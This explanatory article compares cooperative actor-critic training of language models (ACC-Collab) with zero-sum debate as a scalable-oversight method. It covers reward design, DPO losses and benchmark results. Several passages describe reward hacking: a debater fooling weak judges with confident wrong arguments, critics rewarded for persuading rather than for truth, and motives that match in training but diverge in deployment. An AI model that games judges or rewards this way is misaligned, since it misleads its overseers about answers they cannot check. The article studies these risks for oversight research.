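# Training two language models to debate cooperatively, compared with zero-sum debate for scalable oversight

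## What separates debating to be right from debating to win?

Cooperative debate training teaches two language models to work out an answer together. One model answers, the other criticises, and both earn a reward when the final answer is correct. In zero-sum debate, an older proposal, two models argue against each other before a judge, and each earns its reward by winning. The purpose of zero-sum debate is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. The two kinds of exchange can look much alike, but they differ in what reward each model earns and when.

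*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange between two copies of one model about how many gems are in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy muddled its algebra, resorted to trial and error and answered 225. The second correctly found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading that solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560. It now had the right number of rubies but had subtracted 35 from the emeralds. A round later it settled on 595.

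Nobody rewarded either copy for any of this. But suppose a developer wants to train the pair on such questions. This kind of training gives a model's behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the developer has to decide what to score.

One option is to reward both copies for the right answer. The first copy becomes the actor, which answers the question and may revise its answer after receiving criticism. The second becomes the critic, which comments on the actor's answer. The developer has a label, the known correct answer to a training question, which here is 595. Both models earn a point if the actor's last answer matches the label, and neither does if it doesn't. A reward that rises and falls together for both models is called a shared reward.

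The other option uses a judge, a person or model that reads the discussion and rules on the answer. The judge is often less capable than the models it reads. Each copy defends its own number, and the judge's verdict gives one copy a point and takes a point from the other. This is "zero-sum" because one side's gain is the other's loss. The scoring doesn't use a label, so if the first copy convinces the judge that the answer is 225, it gets its point even if the verdict is wrong.

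| What happens | Shared reward (actor, critic) | Zero-sum debate (first copy, second copy) |
|---|---|---|
| The first copy gives up 225 and accepts 595 | 1, 1 | −1, +1 |
| Both hold their ground and the judge picks 595 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Both hold their ground and the judge picks 225 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| The second copy gives up 595 and accepts 225 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |

The shared reward ignores the judge, while the zero-sum column assumes a judge who treats a concession as a defeat. That assumption comes from the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In its example of two debaters arguing over a holiday destination, a debater who proposes Alaska and switches to Hawaii halfway through should lose. The paper grants that this is unnatural in human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk, but it is concerned with the eventual result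 of training, when each debater opens with its best case. Under a shared reward, the actor can change its mind without losing reward, and in the gem problem it gets a reward only if it does.

In the zero-sum game, the critic needs to convince the judge and doesn't need the actor to agree. Under the shared reward, the critic gets no reward for being right if the actor sticks to 225, so it has to find the objection that persuades this particular actor.

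A developer chooses whether the two models' rewards move together or in opposite directions, and separately whether a label or a judge's verdict sets them. Two models could share a reward for an answer that a judge approves, or compete for a reward based on an answer key. In practice, though, cooperative training has mostly drawn its reward from labels, whereas Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions where the supervisor has no label. When a cooperative pair outperforms a competitive one, the difference may therefore come from the labels.

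The two arrangements can be compared by their equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of their zero-sum game, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, which depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. A shared reward removes the conflict between the players, but it does not guarantee a good equilibrium either. An actor and a critic with perfectly aligned interests can still get stuck, because the critic gains nothing by improving criticism that the actor ignores, and the actor gains nothing by listening to empty criticism.

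Both rewards are also only proxies for what the developer wants. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as optimising the proxy in place of the human intention. In the gem problem, the first copy would be hacking the verdict if it learned to defend 225 with confident algebra because this fools judges. The opponent is meant to make such hacking hard. To measure the opponent's effect, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge for an answer and no opponent replies.

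Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that some experiments make the consultant defend an answer it would not endorse, which makes consultancy look worse than it needs to. In their version, the consultant argues for the answer it came up with. Their debates add a critic that may agree or disagree with that answer, and both participants can win or both can lose. So a discussion before a judge need not be zero-sum, and calling a participant a critic does not specify what it is rewarded for.

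### Two research lines with one name

The gem problem and the holiday problem come from different literatures, both of which use the word "debate".

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were concerned with how people can supervise AI systems. People can demonstrate some tasks for a machine to imitate, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. For these, Irving and colleagues suggested training one system to point out the flaws and another to respond, until the dispute comes down to something the person can decide. The debate is meant to produce a trustworthy judgement by someone who knows less than the debaters.

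Du and colleagues designed a procedure, now usually called multi-agent debate, to get better answers. Several copies of a model answer a question independently, then each reads the others' answers and writes an updated one, for any number of rounds. The method involves no judge and no training, only a prompt asking each copy to take the other answers into account. With three copies of a model from early 2023 and two rounds, accuracy on a hundred arithmetic problems was 82%, compared with 67% for a single copy and 69% for a majority vote among copies that didn't see each other's answers. On a hundred grade-school word problems, debate scored 85%, a single copy 77% and majority voting 81%, but the difference between debate and voting was within the margins of error.

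The copies were also "agreeable". Prompts that made each copy more likely to keep its own solution led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates converged on a wrong answer, which the models then confidently affirmed. A group of models can thus behave entirely cooperatively and still agree on a wrong answer, and nothing in the untrained setup penalises them for it.

Du and colleagues identified the 2018 proposal as the work closest to their own, but noted that in it humans assess the debate. Later papers have not always made this distinction so clearly. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate and found no widely accepted definition of it. One early group required the models to reach a common answer, another did not, and a third had them argue "tit for tat" under a judge who manages the exchange and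 produces the final solution. The purpose of the exchange is therefore a better guide to which literature a paper belongs to than the presence of a judge or a combative tone. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, draws the boundary this way, separating debate that helps a judge assess answers from debate that helps models produce them. Elasky and colleagues likewise distinguish judge-mediated debate from round-robin discussion that ends in a vote.

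Cooperative training grew out of the second literature. In its main paper, *ACC-Debate*, posted in October 2024, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) complained that most work in the area treats debate as something that emerges from off-the-shelf models, when it could be learned. By the March 2025 revision, the paper was titled *ACC-Collab*, and the corresponding sentence of the abstract used "collaboration" instead of "debate". The new title is better, because a reader could easily take the older one for a study of Irving's game. The method trains an actor and a critic towards a single objective, that the actor's final answer match the label, and the paper distinguishes this from earlier work that trained models to win arguments.

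### Prompt, reward and goal

"Cooperative" is also ambiguous. It can describe the instruction a model receives, the reward it was trained on, or the goal it is actually pursuing. Writers switch between these meanings, but evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

An instruction is the easiest of these to change, but it can alter the models' tone without changing most of their positions. Qian had committees of two or three models discuss fifty opinion questions on political and social issues, telling them at each turn to seek common ground, to be neutral, or to stress-test the other side's position. Models told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies, depending on the committee, compared with 10% to 19% for models told to stress-test. Yet more than nine in ten of the models' final positions were the same as the ones they chose before the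 discussion. Since these questions have no correct answer, the experiment cannot show whether hostility would help or hurt accuracy, and models did switch answers on the arithmetic problems that Du and colleagues used. It does show that frequent disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that the models are reconsidering their positions.

Unlike an instruction, a training reward alters the model itself, so its effects persist when the instruction changes. Even a cooperative reward can make a model less agreeable. Estornell and colleagues found that their critics were too agreeable before training and more willing to disagree afterwards. One of their examples concerns an experiment by Aronson and Mills on people who go through a severe initiation to join a group. The actor answered, wrongly, that such people rate the group as less interesting. The untrained critic called this correct and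 added a supporting detail, while the trained critic argued for the opposite answer, which was right. If both models get a reward only when the answer is right, a critic that lets an error stand deprives them both of it.

But comparing a discussion's final answer with a label doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning that led to it. In another of their examples, about hurricane seasons, the trained critic argued for the correct answer, "no", partly on the ground that storms peak in late summer, which does not contradict the actor's statement that the Atlantic season starts in June. The argument was bad, but the reward as defined still favors it because it pushes toward the correct answer. One transcript is weak evidence, though. When Estornell and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, grade the reasoning in discussions that ended correctly, the trained teams mostly did as well as the untrained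 ones or better.

*You Only Align Once* (2026) reports an experiment outside debate in which training outweighed a contrary instruction. The researchers fine-tuned a model to cooperate in one game, then placed a hundred copies in a different simulated world, where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. A second population of a hundred used the unmodified model. Every agent in both populations received the same prompt to exploit others, but the fine-tuned agents completed 91.5% of their trades successfully, compared with 21.6% for the unmodified ones.

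The paper goes further and suggests that fine-tuning instils a disposition deeper than compliance, but the evidence for this is thinner. It rests partly on a score of each population's leaning towards cooperation, which began at −0.8 for both. The score rose by 0.046 among the fine-tuned agents and by 0.002 among the others, so even the fine-tuned agents ended nearly where they started. The trade figures establish that the behaviour carried over to a new setting, but not what the agents were aiming at when they traded.

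Training a model with a reward does not by itself make the model pursue reward, as Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A system can earn plenty of reward in training without having that preference. Turner was writing about a particular family of reinforcement learning algorithms, whereas Estornell and colleagues trained on pairs of better and worse replies, but the distinction still applies.

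Suppose the answer key to the gem problem misprints 595 as 559. A critic that aims at correct arithmetic argues for 595, while one that aims to match the key, and has somehow learned of the misprint, argues for 559. A third critic might have no real aim, only a habit of objecting whenever an actor uses trial and error, so it would object here and make mistakes elsewhere. As long as the keys are accurate and the questions are familiar, all three can earn the same reward, so training does not favor any of them. The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general argument that motives that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour in deployment. This is an argument about what could happen, and the post acknowledges that it leaves out the effect of a model's own reflection on its motives, which might matter more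 than anything in the training signal.

Zero-sum debate is vulnerable to the same gap, though it was designed to require less of the debaters. Irving and colleagues' argument relies on incentives, so debaters need not care about the truth, but they must play the game close to optimally. A model trained on verdicts may learn to play that way. It may also learn whatever habits persuaded the judges used in training, and the equilibrium argument gives no assurance about those habits.

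## How are an actor and a critic trained to cooperate?

ACC-Collab, the method of Estornell and colleagues, trains two models, an actor and a critic, to discuss a question in a fixed order of turns. In round 0, the actor answers the question, then the critic reads the question and the answer and comments. In each later round, up to round T, the actor reads the question again along with its last answer and the critic's last comment. It then writes a new answer, and the critic comments on that. The experiments used T = 4, so the actor answered five times. Only the fifth answer counts towards accuracy, so the critic's final comment doesn't affect it.

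Before training, the models' behaviour in these turns depends on their prompts. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, Estornell and colleagues show the actor the earlier messages as answers from several people, labelled only Person 1, Person 2 and so on. They ask the critic to help by "briefly providing some additional details my original response may have missed". Requesting additions rather than objections may partly explain why their untrained critics were so agreeable.

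Training is meant to replace these habits with ones that lead to right answers. Write a(t) for the actor's message in round t, c(t) for the critic's, and y for the label. The objective is to find the actor A and the critic C that achieve

max over A and C of P[ answer in a(T) = y ]

where the probability is an average over the training questions and over the randomness in the models' replies. The formula doesn't mention the critic's comments. They matter only because the actor reads c(T−1) before writing a(T), and c(T−1) is a reply to a(T−1), which came after c(T−2), and so on back to the start.

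### Training one partner at a time

Because each message depends on the one before, Estornell and colleagues compare the discussion to a cooperative Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first, and a follower sees the move and responds. Economists first used it to model firms competing over how much to produce. In the cooperative version, both players want the same outcome, which here is a correct final answer.

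The comparison suggested training the models in turn. The developer first freezes the actor and trains the critic to make that actor's final answers as accurate as possible, then freezes the new critic and trains the actor to make the best use of it. The cycle can repeat, since a critic that suited the old actor may not suit the new one. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that as an actor improves, it makes different mistakes and can act on harder advice. Estornell and colleagues found that one cycle was usually enough. A second cycle sometimes lowered accuracy, so they set aside some questions to check whether further training was doing harm.

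With a shared reward, the highest accuracy that any actor and critic can reach together is the same whichever model is the leader, meaning the one the developer chooses first. In a competitive game, the order can matter a great deal because the player who moves second can exploit the first player's choice.

But the comparison with Stackelberg games is looser for how the models learn. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), which Estornell and colleagues cite for their alternating scheme, the leader chooses its move assuming that the follower will respond as well as it can. The critic in ACC-Collab trains with the actor as it currently is and doesn't look ahead in this way, so the pair can stay stuck, with the critic writing empty comments and the actor ignoring them. The accuracies below are invented to illustrate this.

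| | Critic's comments are empty | Critic's comments are careful |
|---|---|---|
| Actor ignores comments | 60% | 60% |
| Actor follows comments | 55% | 80% |

Training that starts in the top left corner can get stuck there, because a more careful critic leaves accuracy at 60% and an actor that starts following comments lowers it to 55%. A critic whose training accounted for the actor's response would become careful, and the pair would reach 80%. ACC-Collab probably doesn't start near this corner, because off-the-shelf models already revise their answers after reading other answers, as the two copies did in the gem problem, but its alternating training could still get stuck there.

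### Scoring a message before the discussion ends

Even with one model frozen, there is still the problem of deciding which messages deserve credit. The label can only check an answer, and a discussion with five answers and five comments may go right or wrong at any point. Estornell and colleagues deal with this by asking how a discussion would probably end if it continued from a given message. For a message z, a question x and a label y, they define the partial-trajectory reward

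r(z, x, y) = P[ answer in a(T) = y, given x and z ]

If r is 0.8 for a comment, discussions that continue from it end with the correct answer 80% of the time. The same definition works for both models because it scores an answer or a comment by how the discussion ends.

These probabilities aren't known exactly, so the method estimates them with rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the discussion. Estornell and colleagues use one-step rollouts. They simulate one more round from z several times and use the share of correct answers as the estimate. Each simulation ends with the actor revising its answer. If the rollout starts from an actor's answer rather than a critic's comment, the critic comments before the actor revises.

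r is defined by the outcome at round T, but a one-step rollout simulates only the next round, so its estimate could differ from r early in a discussion. For example, a comment that makes the actor doubt its method might lead to the right answer two rounds later, while a comment that simply announces the right answer may work at once. One-step rollouts overrate the second comment relative to the first. Estornell and colleagues found that one-step rollouts produced good training data, and they left a more elaborate approach for later, which would involve simulating many full discussions, replaying the remaining rounds from each message, and training a model to predict r from the results.

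The estimates are also noisy. Suppose a developer runs ten simulations from each of two messages, and both messages have a true r of 0.4. About a quarter of the time, the second message will appear better than the first by 0.2 or more, just by chance. More simulations would reduce this noise but take more computing time.

### Hinting at right and wrong answers

To learn from these scores, a model needs examples of better and worse messages written at the same point in a discussion. Having the model write many messages and picking those with the highest and lowest estimates works badly on hard questions, where a weak model may write almost nothing that leads to the right answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, faced the same difficulty when training a single model, without a critic, on grade-school maths. They sampled thirty solutions to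 each problem and added the human-written solution to the good examples in case the model had found none of its own.

Estornell and colleagues instead use the label to help the model. At each point in the discussion, the model writes one message as usual, called its natural response, and two with an answer in the prompt, called guided trajectories. One prompt contains the correct answer and the other a wrong one. In a guided trajectory, the actor has to justify the answer in its prompt and give it as its final answer. The critic has to come up with details that support the answer, and its instructions describe that answer as correct whether it is or not.

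They then estimate r for all three messages. They keep a pair of messages for training only if one of two gaps is at least as large as a threshold, ε:

- If the message hinted towards the right answer beats the natural message by at least ε, they store the hinted message as preferred and the natural one as rejected.
- Otherwise, if the natural message beats the message hinted towards a wrong answer by at least ε, they store the natural message as preferred and the hinted one as rejected.

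If neither gap is large enough, they don't train on any of the three. Either way, the discussion continues from the natural message.

Suppose the actor is writing its second answer to the gem problem, whose label is 595, and the threshold is 0.2. The messages and estimates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Version | Actor's answer | Critic's comment on an answer of 560 | Estimated r |
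|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 560, with 35 too few emeralds | Suggests checking the addition | 0.4 |
| Hinted towards 595 | 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 | Points out that twice 140 is 280, not 245 | 0.8 |
| Hinted towards 225 | 225, with a confident justification | Argues that the total is 225 | 0.1 |

For the actor, the answer hinted towards 595 beats the natural one by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. That is above the threshold, so the method stores a pair with the correct solution as preferred and the answer of 560 as rejected. The natural answer also beats the one hinted towards 225 by enough to form a pair (0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3), but the algorithm makes that comparison only when the first comparison fails, so it doesn't store a second pair.

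For the critic, the actor's answer of 560 stays the same and only the comments vary. The table gives the comments the same estimates as the actor's answers to keep the arithmetic simple, so the gap is again 0.4. The method stores the comment about the emeralds as preferred and the suggestion to check the addition as rejected. It assesses each comment by how often the actor's next answer is 595 and doesn't use the label directly.

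Whether a natural message becomes a good or a bad example depends on how much the hint improves on it. If the comment about the emeralds had an estimate of only 0.5, its advantage over the natural comment would be 0.1, which is too small. The algorithm would then compare the natural comment with the one arguing for 225 and store the natural comment as preferred. The critic would therefore be trained to imitate the same vague suggestion to check the addition.

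The model therefore tends to learn different things from easy and hard questions. With a threshold of 0.2, a natural message with an estimate above 0.8 can only be the preferred message in a pair, because estimates can't exceed 1 and so no hinted message can beat it by the threshold. Such a pair teaches the model not to abandon a discussion that is going well. A natural message with an estimate below 0.2 can only be the rejected one. For estimates in between, as in the gem example, the order of the two comparisons prioritizes learning a better message over avoiding a worse one.

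### Learning from the pairs

Estornell and colleagues train the model on the stored pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the model more likely to write the preferred message in each pair and less likely to write the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler way to train models on human preferences. Developers had usually started by training a separate model to predict which of two replies people would prefer. They then trained the language model using those predictions as a reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

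Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could skip the separate reward model. Write π(z) for the probability that the model in training gives to a reply z, and π₀(z) for the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. With a reward R and a penalty for drifting of strength β, the best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to

π₀(z) × exp( R(z) / β )

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

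R(z) = β log( π(z) / π₀(z) ) + a term that depends only on the question

A model's probabilities therefore determine, except for that last term, the reward for which it would be the best possible model. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. When both replies answer the same question, the unknown term is the same for both and cancels. The developer can calculate the rest of the difference from the two models.

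Let ρ⁺ be the ratio π/π₀ for the preferred reply and ρ⁻ the same ratio for the rejected one. The standard DPO loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = −E[ log σ( β log ρ⁺ − β log ρ⁻ ) ]

Here E is the average over the stored pairs, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At the start of training the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred reply twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model ranks incorrectly influence each update more than pairs it ranks correctly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that including the frozen copy in the formula limits how far the model drifts, which was the purpose of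 the old penalty.

In ACC-Collab, the prompt at this stage leaves out the hints. The model reads the question and the discussion so far, and training makes it more likely to write what it wrote earlier when the prompt included the answer. The trained critics' comments sometimes still sound like responses to the hint. In the example about severe initiations, the trained critic offers "brief details to argue for the correct answer", which is close to the wording of the hinted prompt. On a new question, however, the critic isn't given the correct answer, so it may argue just as confidently for a guess.

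### Checking the printed loss

The loss printed in the ACC-Collab paper differs from the standard formula. In the notation above, and leaving aside the sum over rounds, it is

L = E[ log σ( ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ ) ]

It has no minus sign, no β, and no logarithms around the ratios.

Without the minus sign, the expression rises as the model gets better at ranking the pairs, so minimising it would train the model to favour the rejected messages. Maximising it instead would fix this, but the missing logarithms would still be a problem. The probability of a long message is the product of the probabilities of all its words or word fragments. If training made each of a hundred fragments 10% more likely, ρ⁺ would be about 13,800, whereas its logarithm would be about 9.5. At that size, σ is practically equal to 1 and the model can learn almost nothing more from the pair. On the rejected side, ρ⁻ starts at 1 and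 can't go below 0, so making the rejected message less likely could never add more than 1 to the difference.

These are probably slips in the write-up rather than in the experiments, because Estornell and colleagues describe their method as standard DPO, cite Rafailov and colleagues for it, and trained their models with TRL, a widely used software library. The printed formula also omits one of the critic's inputs. It has each message depend on the question and the previous round's messages, which is right for the actor, but the critic also reads the answer the actor has just written, which it needs in order to comment on it.

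They also added a term to the loss, taken from Pang and colleagues. Standard DPO rewards a gap between the likelihoods of the two messages, and a model can widen that gap while making both less likely. Suppose the preferred message becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. With β at 0.1, the standard loss is about 0.616, which is lower than in the earlier example where the preferred message became twice as likely. The loss therefore improves even though the model writes the preferred message less often.

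In practice, Pang and colleagues saw the probability of their preferred solutions fall during ordinary DPO training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses the problem mathematically and finds that it can arise when the preferred and rejected replies are similar. This is a concern for ACC-Collab because both messages come from the same model at the same point in a discussion and may share most of their content. The extra term directly penalises the model when the preferred message is unlikely, with an adjustment for the message's length. After one round of training on grade-school maths, Pang and colleagues' model scored 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. Estornell and colleagues gave the term a weight of 1, as Pang and colleagues did, and called the combined procedure "Multi-agent RPO" in their conference slides.

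ACC-Collab also argues that minimising the loss implicitly maximises r, and therefore the accuracy of the final answer. This is a reasonable motive for the method but too strong as a mathematical claim. A pair enters the training data in the same way whether its gap is 0.2 or 0.8, so the loss doesn't reflect how much better the preferred message was. Some gaps will also be due to chance in the rollouts. And in the usual DPO procedure, both replies come from the frozen model under its ordinary prompt, whereas every pair in ACC-Collab includes one message that the model wrote with a hint. Without the hint, the frozen model may assign that message a very low probability. We can only tell how much these problems matter by measuring the accuracy of trained teams on new questions.

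### A reward for changing the actor's mind

The critic's reward depends on how its comments change the actor's answers, not on whether the comments are true. If a false objection leads the actor to the right answer more often than a sound one does, training rewards the false objection more.

There is a good case for rewarding a critic for how much its comments improve the actor's revisions. Kim and colleagues varied the critic and the actor separately on writing tasks. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one, another model rated the comments more highly, but on average the actor followed them barely more closely and its revisions improved only a little more. When they gave the same comments to a larger actor, the revisions improved much more. A comment that looks good may be too hard for a given actor to use, and training a critic only on how good its comments look would not discourage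 this.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) takes a similar approach to ACC-Collab. It rewards a critic when its comments lead to revisions that evaluators prefer, without assessing the comments themselves. Both the comments and the revisions improved. So rewarding a critic for the effects of its comments need not teach it to write comments that work but are wrong, and accurate criticism may often be the easiest way to get better revisions.

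But an improvement after a comment is not always due to the comment. Kim and colleagues note that a capable actor may fix its answer without following the advice, and that good advice may fail because the actor can't carry it out. ACC-Collab partly addresses this problem by comparing different comments on the same answer by the same actor. If the actor would have corrected itself anyway, the estimates for both comments rise without widening the gap between them. Apart from noise in the rollouts, the gap is a fair measure of which comment worked better. It doesn't show why the comment worked, so a bad argument for the right answer, like the one about hurricane seasons, can score as high as a good one.

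A critic can also learn to influence an actor without learning when its influence is needed. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on grade-school maths with the actor frozen, and tried three rewards based on the actor's answers. The first was for a correct revision, and the second was for improvement from the first answer to the revision. Both produced cautious critics, which rarely made the actor abandon a right answer but didn't fix many wrong ones. The third gave the critic 1 point for getting a wrong answer corrected and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. It produced an aggressive critic, which fixed more errors but also put more right answers at risk. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

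A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has to follow some general policy, and the best policy depends on the reward. If the reward for correcting an error is five times the reward for leaving a right answer alone, it makes sense for the critic to object often. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding the critic for judging the actor's answers correctly.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found something similar for website generation. It compared critics trained only to judge correctly, critics trained only to help with the next revision, and critics trained on both. Critics trained on both did best. Training only for correct judgement worked better than training only for helpfulness on one benchmark and worse on the other, so rewarding a critic only for its effect on the revision is incomplete but isn't always worse than rewarding only correct judgement.

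It is unclear how far this applies to ACC-Collab. Training never directly rewards its critic for judging an answer correctly, but the training pairs do contain some information about when to object. When the actor is wrong, the preferred comment in the stored pair often argues against the actor's answer. When the actor is right and likely to stay right, the only available pair ranks the natural comment above an argument for a wrong answer, which teaches the critic not to argue against correct answers. The balance between these lessons depends on which questions pass the threshold. The actor also trains after the critic, so it may learn which comments to ignore.

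The trained critics in the published examples still missed some errors. In one example, the actor wrongly answered "a zygote" to a science question. The trained critic agreed and defended the answer by explaining why two of the other options had to be incorrect.

### Where the method uses the label

ACC-Collab needs the label at each stage of making its training data. It uses the label to hint at the right answer, to choose an answer known to be wrong for the opposite hint, and to check which rollouts succeed. The rollout results then determine which message in each pair is preferred. DPO doesn't use the label directly, but every pair it trains on depends on the label. After training, the actor and the critic can discuss questions that have no label.

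The method therefore suits the benchmarks that Estornell and colleagues chose, which are mostly yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is the other one, and a program can check an answer by comparing a word or a letter. They acknowledge that they rely on right and wrong answers being easy to establish. A report or a research plan has no answer key, so for creative writing and research reports Kim and colleagues used scores from a judge model, which brings the judge's errors into training.

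A faulty label does more damage here than if it were only used to grade final answers. When the key to the gem problem is misprinted as 559 instead of 595, the hinted critic has to invent reasons for 559, and a rollout counts as a success whenever the actor accepts them. If that happens often enough to pass the threshold, training teaches the critic to write the invented argument and the actor to accept it. The discussion doesn't prevent this, because a rollout counts as a failure if the actor resists and answers 595.

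## How much did cooperative training improve the answers?

After training, the pairs usually answered better than untrained models in discussion. Estornell and colleagues trained three small open models: Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). They tested them on five benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), BBH (several kinds of reasoning puzzle), SCIQ (multiple-choice science questions) and ARC (multiple-choice reasoning questions).

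Three of the baselines used untrained copies of a model: the multi-agent debate of Du and colleagues with two copies, the same debate with four, and a variant in which the copies take on different personas. The other three involve training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers, DebateGPT trains a single model on answers that debates produced, and DebateTune trains models to argue persuasively. Every method had five rounds of discussion.

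Each cell below gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four untrained copies, then of ACC-Collab after one cycle of training and after two.

| Benchmark | Llama-3 | Mistral | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 81.1 → 88.7 → 89.4 | 79.8 → 87.7 → 89.3 | 75.9 → 84.0 → 84.5 |
| MMLU | 63.5 → 64.4 → 68.3 | 56.2 → 61.0 → 67.2 | 57.8 → 51.0 → 55.5 |
| BBH | 51.4 → 59.3 → 57.4 | 46.2 → 51.9 → 60.1 | 44.9 → 51.3 → 47.5 |
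| SCIQ | 92.3 → 95.2 → 94.8 | 85.6 → 90.2 → 90.5 | 90.3 → 91.8 → 90.9 |
| ARC | 87.4 → 88.1 → 86.9 | 82.3 → 84.3 → 85.6 | 84.3 → 85.2 → 84.9 |

Averaged over the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, ACC-Collab scored 3.7 points higher after one cycle of training than four untrained copies of the model. This comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the best baseline was usually a trained one. Against the best baseline in each case, the average gain was 1.5 points. ACC-Collab was ahead in thirteen cases, sometimes by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, and behind in two, both on MMLU. The gap there was large for Gemma-2, which scored 51.0% against the best baseline's 57.8%, and a second cycle of training closed only part of it.

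Estornell and colleagues say that one training cycle is usually enough, which fits their results for Llama-3 and Gemma-2 better than those for Mistral. The second cycle added 3.5 points on average for Mistral, including a rise from 51.9% to 60.1% on BBH. It added 0.2 points for Llama-3, and for Gemma-2 the gains and losses cancelled out.

### Was it the actor or the critic?

Estornell and colleagues paired a trained actor with an untrained critic, and the reverse, to see which partner mattered more. With Llama-3 on BoolQ, the trained actor reached 86.7% with an untrained critic, the trained critic reached 83.4% with an untrained actor, and the fully trained pair reached 88.7%. Over all fifteen cases, training only the actor gave an average gain of 3.1 points over four untrained copies, and training only the critic gave 2.3. Training both added only about half a point, on average, to the gain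 from training the actor alone.

The relative effects of training the actor and the critic varied between models. For Mistral on BBH, a trained critic with an untrained actor scored 51.8%, almost the same as the trained pair, while a trained actor with an untrained critic scored 49.3%. Gemma-2's loss on MMLU came mainly from training the actor, which lowered the score by about six points on its own, compared with about one point for training only the critic.

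These comparisons are a little rough. Estornell and colleagues give no accuracy for an untrained actor with an untrained critic, so the gains include any effect of switching from an open discussion among four copies to one with two roles. The tests also favour the critic, because it is tested with an untrained actor, as it was in training, while the actor trained with the trained critic but is tested without it.

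On BoolQ, the trained actors were already more accurate than the other methods' models in round 0, before the critic's first comment, so part of the gain can't be due to discussion. Learning to write the hinted answers without the hints should make an actor better at answering similar questions on its own. None of the baselines trains a single model on pairs of better and worse answers, so ACC-Collab's lead over SFT and DebateGPT might come from collaboration or just from a better way of training the model that answers.

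Accuracy also rose between the first answer and the last. After two cycles, ACC-Collab had a larger average percentage improvement over the five rounds than any other method, for all three base models. But a model may improve by revising its answer without reading anyone's comments. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this with untrained models in *The Cost of Consensus*. They had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer difficult arithmetic word problems, revise twice, and vote. A single copy answering once got 25.6% right. The ten copies got 58.8% right when they read each other's reasoning, 61.0% when they revised alone, and 63.2% when they read reasoning about unrelated problems.

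The copies could write only a few hundred words at a time, so extra turns may have helped by letting them write more. Whatever the cause, improvement over rounds is weak evidence of collaboration. A similar control for ACC-Collab would have the trained actor revise its answer without comments, or with comments on a different question.

### What the critic learned

The critic became less agreeable after training on several questions, including the one about severe initiations. Another concerned a friend who claims that a crisis always gets in the way of a holiday. The actor wrongly diagnosed psychological reactance, which is resistance to a threat to one's freedom. The untrained critic called this correct and elaborated on it. The trained critic disagreed and explained why the friend's belief better fits illusory correlation, which is the perception of a link between events that are barely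 related.

Not all the new disagreement is this good. In a puzzle about people swapping presents, the actor concluded that Gertrude had the white one. The trained critic argued for the brown one, even though by its own account she got the brown one from Dave and then swapped it with Alice for the white one. On a question about rocks, the trained critic still endorsed the actor's wrong answer, which combined two of the options. Its comment had become more detailed but no more critical, with accurate details about limestone turning into marble and granite into gneiss.

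These examples all begin with a wrong answer, so the critic is right to disagree. Estornell and colleagues don't report how often the trained critic objects to right answers, so the transcripts don't show whether it learned to spot errors or just to object more. The accuracy figures are more reassuring, since an untrained actor usually did better with the trained critic than four untrained copies did together.

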